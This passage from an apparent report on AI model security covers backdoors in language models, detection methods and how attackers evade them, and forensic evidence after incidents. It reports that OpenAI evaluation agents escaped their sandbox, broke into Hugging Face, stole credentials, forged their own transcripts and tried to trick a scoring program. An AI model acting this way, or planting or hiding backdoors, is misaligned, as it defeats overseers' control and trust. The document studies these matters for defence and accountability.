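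The proof is that if a tester without the key found an application on which this model and the ordinary one disagreed, that application would contain a valid signature. The tester would have forged it, which is supposed to be infeasible. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography already assumes that these functions exist. Under that assumption, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and no efficient tester who sees only the outputs can detect it. A tester who has the weights may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but still can't find an input that triggers it.

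They prove a stronger result for a much simpler kind of model, in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The model has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)).

Here x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, b is another random number, and g·x means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. Training keeps g and b fixed and adjusts only how much each unit counts towards the decision.

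The attacker chooses a secret list k, then picks each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the unit gives 0.81. Adding k when g·k is 3.5 raises the sum to 3.6, and the unit gives −0.81. Because every unit changes sign, their total does too, and the decision flips.

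Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these lists from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently. The backdoor's one weakness is that anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k and use it on any other application.

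### Why ordinary backdoors may still be findable

In both constructions the attacker builds the model or controls its random numbers, whereas someone who posts 250 documents on the web does neither. The stronger result also needs a layer of random weights that training does not change, but developers normally train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

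Later researchers have extended the theory. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power. It also describes earlier work that covers language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program to hide how it works. That result requires even the models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs, and ordinary models don't contain them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the scrambling is still impractical.

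Poisoned data gives an attacker less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers. A defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers. If the rule that identifies triggers is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training run will fail to learn it too.

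Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret key, neither side's models did better than guessing.

This helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger working. Kaneko treats discovering that a backdoor exists as a separate problem, and Halden faces that problem as long as its model behaves normally.

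### Tracing a backdoor to its source

One answer to corrupted references is to start keeping evidence long before anyone signs the model. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record each web document's address and collection time, and every filter they applied. For text that another model wrote, the record should name that model, because a model can pass a hidden trait to another model with the same base through seemingly unrelated text. They would also plant known malicious samples to test whether the filters catch them.

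These records become useful once someone finds a trigger. Suppose a customer finds one in Halden's model, and Halden has kept 100 checkpoints from the training run. Halden first tries the trigger on the middle checkpoint. If it works there, the backdoor appeared in the first half of training, and otherwise in the second. By repeatedly halving the remaining range, Halden can find the earliest checkpoint with the backdoor in seven tests. It can then search the data used up to that point for the trigger phrase and look up where the matching documents came from.

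The search can fail if clean training weakened the backdoor for a while, because a test may then point to the wrong half. Banerjee and Aarne also describe "inductive backdoors", which a model acquires by generalising from its examples. Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears anywhere in the data, so a text search would not find them.

Repeating segments of the training, as in a proof of training, could expose an engineer who secretly fine-tuned the model. It could also expose an intruder who altered the code during the run, provided that the verifier uses a clean copy of the code. But it would reproduce any backdoor that came from the data, and so would not reveal it. The same is true of a backdoor that came from rigged random numbers, if the verifier reused them.

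Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say the verifier should supply the random numbers, demand proof that they were generated honestly, or have several servers generate them together. For example, Halden, a regulator and a university could each choose a secret number and publish its hash. They would then reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed for a standard public generator. If all three reveal their numbers, one honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable. This works when the customer prescribes the training method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the customer is also paying for the developer's expertise.

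### Searching a model with no clean version

A developer without such records has to search the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for openly released models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text from the model and looks for recurring strings, because models tend to memorise poisoned examples. It then ranks these strings as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and attention. The user does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

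Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. The method requires the trusted base model that the suspect was made from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base. The program subtracts the base weights from the suspect's and scores how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the program compares these scores with those from the clean versions. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

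Other researchers examine LoRA adapters, small add-on files that people share as a cheap form of fine-tuning. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on examples of clean and poisoned adapters. The best reported results are:

| Method | Backdoors found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner that runs the model, apparently Microsoft's, as Khilar reports | 36 of 41 models (88%) | None |
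| Khilar's comparison with the base model | A trigger token named in 14 of 14 models | None among six clean models in a separate detection test |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapter detector | All, for base models with two to three billion weights | None |
| *Watch the Weights*, which checks each prompt, as Khilar reports | 56% to 100% of prompts with a trigger | At most 1% of prompts |

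Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a test that wrongly flags one in ten clean models would still flag none of the six more than half the time. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that its scanner marked all five clean models as suspicious in an early trial during development.

The methods also work best on particular kinds of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says that Microsoft's scanner focuses mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a backdoor that activates for users obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor.

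Khilar's method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar added the test's score to the training error, so that training lowered the score, the method failed to identify the trigger in either of the two models at any penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time. The method also can't find poison that was already in the base model, and its main experiments used models with fewer than 500 million weights. Detectors for adapters may not scale well either. Khilar cites a study in which the AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with seven billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis degrades significantly on large, complex models.

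### Four layers of defence

Banerjee and Aarne do not expect any single check to be enough. They propose four layers: protecting the systems that hold the model and its data, auditing the data, auditing the model, and AI control, which means treating a model in use as possibly compromised and restricting what it can do. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

Protecting the systems is the most familiar of these tasks and consists largely of access controls, logs and signatures. These can stop an intruder from swapping files and make it harder for one engineer to act alone, but they don't protect against poisoned data that the developer collects from the public web.

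To show how hard data auditing is, Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would then have to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. At the average document length in Souly and colleagues' experiments, these would contain 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the 100 trillion tokens that a very large model might be trained on. (Banerjee and Aarne get 0.00029% because they assume shorter documents.) This tiny percentage understates the filter's value, because planting 250,000 documents unnoticed is much harder than planting 250. A more serious threat is text designed to get past the filter. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer attack, in which a language model failed to identify the poisoned samples even when given an exact description of the attack.

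Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing models with automated tests at every checkpoint. They think tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to find a backdoor, and prefer methods that also examine the weights. The detection results support this preference for small models, but give little reason for confidence that such methods work on the largest ones.

AI control is the only layer that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor first, so it could help even against undetectable backdoors. For classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar defence that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the decisions. This cancels the attacker's change to the input if the change is smaller than the noise, but an attacker who expects the noise can make a larger change. For language models, a monitor can check the internal calculations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple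 detectors that recognised, with an AUC above 0.99, when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, but warns that an attacker might evade a known detector by training the model against it.

Control works best when the harmful act is easy to recognise. For example, a hospital can require a doctor's approval before a model deletes a patient's record. It is much harder to catch a coding model that introduces security flaws no more often than ordinary models make mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with this scenario. They suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work, which would help unless the developers had all trained on the same poisoned pages.

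## Whether evidence holds when the company keeping it has an interest

A company that discovers its model weights have been stolen or altered usually holds most of the evidence. It may want to play down the incident to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, and an intruder may have changed its records without its knowledge. Sceptics conclude that outsiders should give the company's account little weight until someone independent has checked it. Others reply that nobody can reconstruct an incident without the company's records and staff, so outsiders have to work with what it provides.

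In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's internal systems, where they looked for material connected with the evaluation. Although this was not a theft of weights, Hugging Face distributes millions of models made by others, so it had to find out who the intruder was and whether any models had been altered.

### What the victim's records established

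Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after it cut off the intruder. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials (the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in). It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the site). It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them.

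A detailed timeline followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents worked from a computer that belonged to neither company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. Hugging Face then matched the commands in those logs with entries in its own logs.

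The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and analysts found the rest after reproducing the encryption key. A company that stopped at the simple search could have honestly reported a much smaller loss.

The 17,600 figure is a minimum, because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Fortune (2026) reports that it also counts attempts, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noted that whenever the agent sent a cloud service a destructive command, it used an option that only simulates the action. If the log had left out the options, the agent would have appeared to be trying to destroy things.

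Hugging Face concluded that the intruder had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the evaluation, and had read some search records. noze adds that the intruder read an internal database but never wrote to it, and that network records rule out bulk extraction. Such records are good evidence that terabytes of weights did not leave, but smaller files did. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes an agent downloading a private 731-megabyte file, and the 4.4-gigabyte version of Mistral-7B is only about six times as large.

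### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

Hugging Face said it had "verified clean" the software packages it publishes, which, according to noze, means that their hashes matched the expected values. For the models it hosts, Hugging Face said only that it had found no evidence of tampering, and it did not explain in the disclosure how it had looked.

A company's statement that it found no alteration is stronger evidence if its search was likely to find one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder altered a model. If the search would catch 90% of alterations and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%, so the statement is weak evidence. Comparing every hosted file with a hash stored beyond the intruder's reach would catch nearly all alterations, while searching the logs for suspicious commands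 might miss many.

The statement also covered only public models, so a customer with a private model on the site could not conclude from it that that model was unaltered.

A review after an incident can also miss changes that were made and then undone. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its source code, according to noze. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository on 13 July and proposed merging the change into the main version. The proposal was in a separate draft that never reached a release, and deleting it left the main version unchanged. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face was describing the code that remained after its review. A review limited to what remained would also miss weights that an intruder altered and then restored.

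Users can check the files against the publisher's signed manifest, if there is one, instead of relying on Hugging Face's word. If the model is unsigned, they need a hash that they or someone else saved before the intrusion.

### Identifying the operator took both companies' records

Hugging Face's logs were detailed, but they mostly recorded accounts and machines that the agents had taken over or borrowed. The agents logged in with Hugging Face users' credentials, worked from a computer that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal, and passed messages through public websites. Tracing an action to its apparent source would usually have led to another victim or a free service.

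OpenAI did not realise it was responsible either. It says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's own research systems. The next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, which Tom's Hardware points out was roughly ten days after the main attack.

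The server's name was therefore the one clue available to Hugging Face that pointed directly to OpenAI. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's analysts had noticed it before the 16 July disclosure. The name alone would have been weak grounds for an accusation, because OpenAI could have been another victim, or an attacker could have planted the name to mislead investigators. The stolen credentials made the case much stronger, because each company had found them before it knew what the other had found.

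Agreement between the companies' later accounts is weaker evidence. OpenAI (2026) says, in a 28 July update to its first account, that it had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The timeline and OpenAI's reports may therefore agree because they repeat the same information. Investigators who want two independent accounts should save a record of what each party knew before the two started talking.

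A thief is unlikely to help in this way. If Halden traced its stolen weights to a server abroad that Corvin had rented, Corvin would have no reason to ask for credentials to be cancelled. Halden would need the hosting company's customer records, and the name on them might be false.

### How the operator's account changed

OpenAI's first account said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. A reader could take this to mean that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face. The August report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and that staff connected it with Hugging Face only a day later. The first account also referred to a "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI added that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It dated the addition and left the original text below it, so readers can compare the two versions. If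 a company rewrites a page without saying so, readers can compare the versions only if somebody saved the earlier one.

The August report also contains admissions that damage OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to the same type of evaluation but decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal server, and they restarted the evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

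Outsiders have less reason to doubt an admission like this than a claim that protects the company. But a company can admit some failures and leave out worse ones. OpenAI also could not easily have stayed silent, because by 20 July Hugging Face had the server's name and knew about the shared storage account.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for another research group, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August.

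OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered the models involved, the agents' instructions and reasoning, and whether the agents had cooperated or hidden their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The public therefore still has only OpenAI's account of the questions most likely to embarrass the company.

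The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

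The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method can miss agents whose involvement nobody had anticipated. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board the agents had improvised on an internal server. OpenAI also supplied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

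With both sets of records, the investigators could test whether transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot support a much more precise figure, because even if they traced all 100 messages, the true share could be as low as about 97%.

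This test makes it harder to hide evidence, because a company that withholds an agent's transcript must also remove that agent's messages. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, so the test would not expose a company that had carefully removed both. Hugging Face's records would be a better check, because OpenAI did not control them.

Even with these limits, Wijk and colleagues revised the companies' account of what the agents wanted. Both companies had said the agents wanted to steal the evaluation's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents seemed more interested in how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. The investigators also estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of these had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which recorded what the agents did on its systems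 but not how they had organised themselves inside OpenAI.

The investigation did not settle whether anyone had altered a hosted model. In July noze had noted that nobody independent had confirmed Hugging Face's findings, and METR's terms excluded the question. Both companies had hired outside security specialists, but these are less independent than an investigator whom neither company chose. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and should also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

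### When the intruder can alter the records

OpenAI's records were also less reliable because the agents had been trying to falsify them. The agents believed the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

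Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious tests. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently good forgery might be undetectable. An agent had to set up the method before using it, and the transcript recorded these preparations, so the investigators could tell where a transcript became unreliable. Schneier and Kelsey's design offers similar protection, because an intruder cannot forge entries made before he took over.

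The messages are less certain evidence. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that hosted the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators never saw an agent succeed in deleting or editing a message, and they think it unlikely that tampering affected the copy, but they cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to an outside witness every hour from 8 July, the investigators could have checked the earlier messages against those hashes.

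It is also unclear whether all the older messages survive. Willison's timeline of the conference talk says that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after a server failure on 4 July, while OpenAI's report says that staff preserved the server's storage. These could both be true if staff kept a copy and then cleared the live system. An outsider would need a record made before the deletion to tell whether any such copy is complete.

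The investigators also had to trust a tool made by the company under investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run agents involved in the attack. The investigators found errors in its analysis and say they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. A second analysis with another developer's model would have helped expose such errors, but the investigators would have had to send OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or run that model on OpenAI's premises.

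OpenAI had moved the research model behind most of the attack to restricted storage, and the investigators could not query it. According to OpenAI, staff had shut down all work with this family of models by 23 July, but they found and shut down another checkpoint from the family on 29 July. So even a company searching urgently for every copy of its own weights in use can miss one for six days. Restricted storage prevents further use of the checkpoints but does not prove to outsiders that OpenAI has kept them unchanged. If OpenAI gave METR a hash of each checkpoint now, METR could confirm a year later that it was testing the same weights.

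### Using a model without having its weights

In April 2026 Anthropic faced questions about unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had released only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online chat channel gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that this gave the group part of the access it needed. The group guessed the model's address from what it knew of Anthropic's earlier practices, and was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report.

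Reports that someone has "gained access to a model" can mean that the person used it or that they have its weights. Members of this group could send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer would. The weights stayed on the servers that ran the model, so whoever controlled those servers could cut the group off and might have a record of every question it asked. A thief who has the weights can run the model on his own computers, where the owner can't cut him off or record his questions. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group had the weights.

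Investigators would also need different evidence. Hashing Anthropic's files would not detect the group's use of the model, because using a model does not change it, and there is no suspect model to test for a fingerprint. Investigators would have to examine logins and requests, some of which may be in the contractor's logs. If the group used a contractor's valid account, investigators would have to separate the group's requests from the contractor's legitimate work. The contractor may be as reluctant as Anthropic to publish the findings.

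Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web, it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. That did not rule out weeks of unauthorised use through the contractor's systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities. It is unclear how the investigation ended.

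### What each method shows, and to whom

The table applies the main methods to four imagined incidents at Halden. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work, not results from real cases. "Fingerprints" includes watermarks.

| Incident | Method | What it can show | To whom | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised employee copies a checkpoint | Logging | Which account read the file, and how much data left | Halden, and anyone it allows to see the log | Halden's; witnesses can confirm only that nobody edited the log later |
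| | Integrity checks | Nothing, because the original has not changed | – | – |
| | Attestation | Which machines received the key, if Halden encrypts its weights | Halden | The chip maker's for the machines, Halden's for the key server's log |
| | Fingerprints | Nothing until the copy turns up | – | – |
| An intruder swaps the weights on a server | Logging | A file change or a load without approval, unless the intruder suppressed the entry | Halden | Halden's, if the intruder did not control the log |
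| | Integrity checks | That the file or the answers differ from the trusted reference | Halden, and customers who have the reference | That of whoever supplied the reference and whoever ran the check |
| | Attestation | That the server loaded unapproved weights, but not a later change in memory | Halden, and customers who check the reports | The chip maker's, and that of whoever keeps the list of approved hashes |
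| | Fingerprints | That the new model is unrelated to the old one; little if the intruder only fine-tuned it | Anyone who can run the test | That of whoever ran the test |
| Halden changes its model and denies it | Logging | The change, if Halden recorded it | A regulator or court that can see the log | Halden's |
| | Integrity checks | For an open model, exactly what changed; for a closed one, a shift in its answers | Anyone who kept the earlier file or answers | That of whoever kept them, supported by any signature Halden gave |
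| | Attestation | That the hash of the weights changed between two reports | Anyone who kept the earlier report | The chip maker's, but Halden can open its own servers |
| | Fingerprints | Usually nothing, because the changed model still descends from the old one | – | – |
| A leaked copy appears online | Logging | Which reads and transfers came before the leak | Halden, and then the police or a court | Halden's |
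| | Integrity checks | That the file is an exact copy, if the hashes match | Anyone who has the file and Halden's earlier hash | That of whoever stored the dated hash |
| | Attestation | Nothing about the copy; the key server's log may suggest where it came from | Halden | Halden's |
| | Fingerprints | That the copy descends from Halden's model, and perhaps which server's copy it came from | Anyone who has the weights and what the test requires | That of the witness who stored the registered mark and the expert who ran the test |

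Logging is the only method that helps with all four incidents, but it also depends most on Halden's honesty. A leaked copy is the easiest case for outsiders because they can examine it without Halden's permission, though they still need something Halden fixed in advance, such as a hash or a registered mark.

### When the company denies the change

The hardest case is a company that changes a closed model and denies it, because the company controls the weights, logs and servers. Suppose the hospital uses Halden's model to summarise patients' records and notices in June that the summaries leave out more allergies than they did in April. It has 500 summaries from April, so it asks the model to summarise the same records again and compares the two sets. The difference is far larger than chance would explain.

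Halden could reply that it changed only the instructions the model receives with each request, not the weights. Or it could blame a software fault, like the one at Anthropic that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. The hospital's comparison shows that the service changed, but not what caused the change.

A signed report from April would limit what Halden could claim. If the chip signed one hash for the weights in April and a different one in June, Halden could no longer say that the weight files were identical. It could still say that it had saved the same numbers in a different format, which also changes the hash. Matching hashes would support Halden, but only as far as the hospital trusts that nobody tampered with Halden's servers.

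If the servers produce no signed reports, the hospital or a regulator needs the April weights, so that an expert can replay some of the June answers on them. Halden could give a copy to an outside body in advance, but that body would have to guard it against thieves as carefully as Halden does. Halden could instead give the regulator a hash in April, which would be useless to a thief, and hand over the weights only if a dispute arose. The regulator could then use the hash to confirm that they were the April weights. But the hash is of no use if Halden says in June that it has deleted those weights.

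## Whether traces are enough to hold someone to account

Even if Halden's records survive every challenge and an expert confirms that Corvin is running a copy of Halden's model, people disagree about how much this achieves.

Optimists argue that the people best placed to copy weights are employees, contractors and licensees, who have jobs and contracts to lose and mostly live where a court can reach them. If they know that every read leaves a record and every copy carries a mark, few will take the risk. If someone does, the owner can sue them and perhaps the rival that uses the copy.

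Sceptics reply that the theft of weights cannot be reversed. A court can order Corvin to delete its copy, but no test can prove that Corvin has no other. Nor will an order stop a foreign intelligence service, which will ignore it, or an anonymous uploader, who will never receive it. Sceptics would rather spend the money on preventing theft, and want the law to impose duties on custodians before any theft occurs.

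### From a trace to a sanction

A full case against Corvin has five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

| Step | Evidence it needs | Where cases stop |
|---|---|---|
| Event: someone copied or altered the weights | Records of reads and transfers, or a failed integrity check | The custodian kept no log, or nobody read it |
| Lineage: the suspect model descends from the original | A matching hash, a registered mark or a test on the weights | The suspect model is private, or both models have the same public ancestor |
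| Actor: a particular person or company did it | Logins, devices, payments, messages, witnesses | The trail ends at a stolen password or a rented server |
| Breach: the actor broke a duty | A contract, licence or statute, and often proof of what the actor knew or intended | The copying was permitted, or the intent is unproven |
| Remedy: someone can impose a penalty | A defendant or assets within reach | The defendant is unknown, abroad or a government |

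If Halden is 90% sure of each of the first four steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Courts do not multiply probabilities like this, but the figure shows how a case with no obviously weak step could meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" and still fail the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

Some cases can be decided without finding out who copied the weights. When the South Korean government eliminated Naver Cloud from its contest for national AI models, it was enough that the model contained another company's weights, because the contest's rules made the entrant responsible. Lineage tests are much more useful under such rules, since the test identifies the model and the rules establish who is accountable for it.

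### What trade secret law requires of the owner

In the United States, the most direct law against stealing weights is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes the theft of trade secrets a crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners the right to sue under federal law. Under both, information is a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

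Halden could easily show that its weights are valuable, but it would have more trouble meeting the first condition if every engineer could download them to a laptop. Access limits, encryption and confidentiality agreements therefore make theft harder and also give Halden a legal case if theft happens anyway. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download no longer has a secret to protect and has to rely on its licence instead.

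Corvin can be liable even if it never broke into anything. An owner can sue a company that acquires or uses a secret if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. If Corvin bought the weights from a broker and believed the sale was legitimate, Halden could send Corvin the lineage evidence and the dated logs. If Corvin kept using the model after that, it would find it much harder to claim it didn't know the weights had been improperly obtained.

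Publication weakens this remedy. A thief who uploads the weights to a public site is still liable, but people who download them later can argue that the information is no longer secret. Halden therefore has a strong reason to act within hours of a leak, even though investigating it may take weeks.

Owners have three years to sue, counted from when they discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If Halden's logs recorded the copying in 2026 and nobody read them until 2030, Corvin could argue that the deadline had passed.

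An owner that wins its case can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, and the court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. The court can also order the defendant to stop using the secret. These remedies work against a company with customers and a bank account in the United States, which may be why optimists and sceptics about accountability are often thinking of different kinds of thief.

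### Getting a log or a match into court

The side that offers a log as evidence must first show that it is genuine. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of electronic data matches the original, instead of testifying in court. Usually, an examiner copies Halden's log server, hashes the original and the copy, and certifies that the hashes match. Halden must give Corvin notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records a system generates automatically, if the system produces accurate results.

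These certificates settle only whether the data is authentic. Corvin can still object that the log is irrelevant or contains hearsay, and an engineer accused of the theft can still say that someone else used his password. A hash that an examiner computes during the investigation cannot reveal edits made before that day, so Halden would still need the earlier roots it sent to witnesses.

A lineage finding is an inference, so it needs more than a certificate. An expert can present it only if the judge finds, under Rule 702, that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often consider a method's known error rate, so a test with a proven limit on false accusations has an advantage over one that has only been tried on a few hundred models.

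Halden might instead submit a program's report without an expert to explain it. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for such evidence. Machine-generated evidence would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human witness would, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The public could comment until February 2026, and the rule cannot take effect before December 2027, if at all. It would probably matter more for lineage tests than for access logs, which only record events.

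### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented American case about stolen AI technology involved documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took files about the chips, networks and software the company uses to train and run large models. The case needed no lineage test because the files were Google's own, but it went through all the other steps.

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. According to The Wire China, he uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the total was 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages by spring 2023. Prosecutors said about 2,400 of those pages contained trade secrets.

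The activity logs from Ding's laptop were the central record of the copying. They also recorded him deleting thousands of the PDF files on his last morning at Google and emptying the trash, which is hard to explain as routine cleanup. Messages and documents showed that, while still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could reproduce Google's computing platform.

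The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected the theft, but the trial evidence described by The Wire China shows that it did so late and only in part. In early December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without knowing about the other uploads.

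Late that month, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within an hour, and its investigators then found hundreds of uploads in logs the company already had.

Google's witnesses said that one logging system captured about three trillion data points a day, and another recorded six million uploads and downloads. Ding's method removed the authors' names and folder locations that the monitoring software looked for. But simply comparing his badge swipes with his laptop's connections could have raised the alarm earlier, because he had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while the laptop was connecting from China.

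### Proof of copying without proof of purpose

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls these the first convictions for economic espionage related to AI. Both sets of counts covered the same seven groups of secrets, but only economic espionage requires the defendant to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

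Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August. The prosecution had charged Ding over uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that he meant to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from September and October 2023. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intention during the uploads from his later conduct. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December 2023, after that conduct. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

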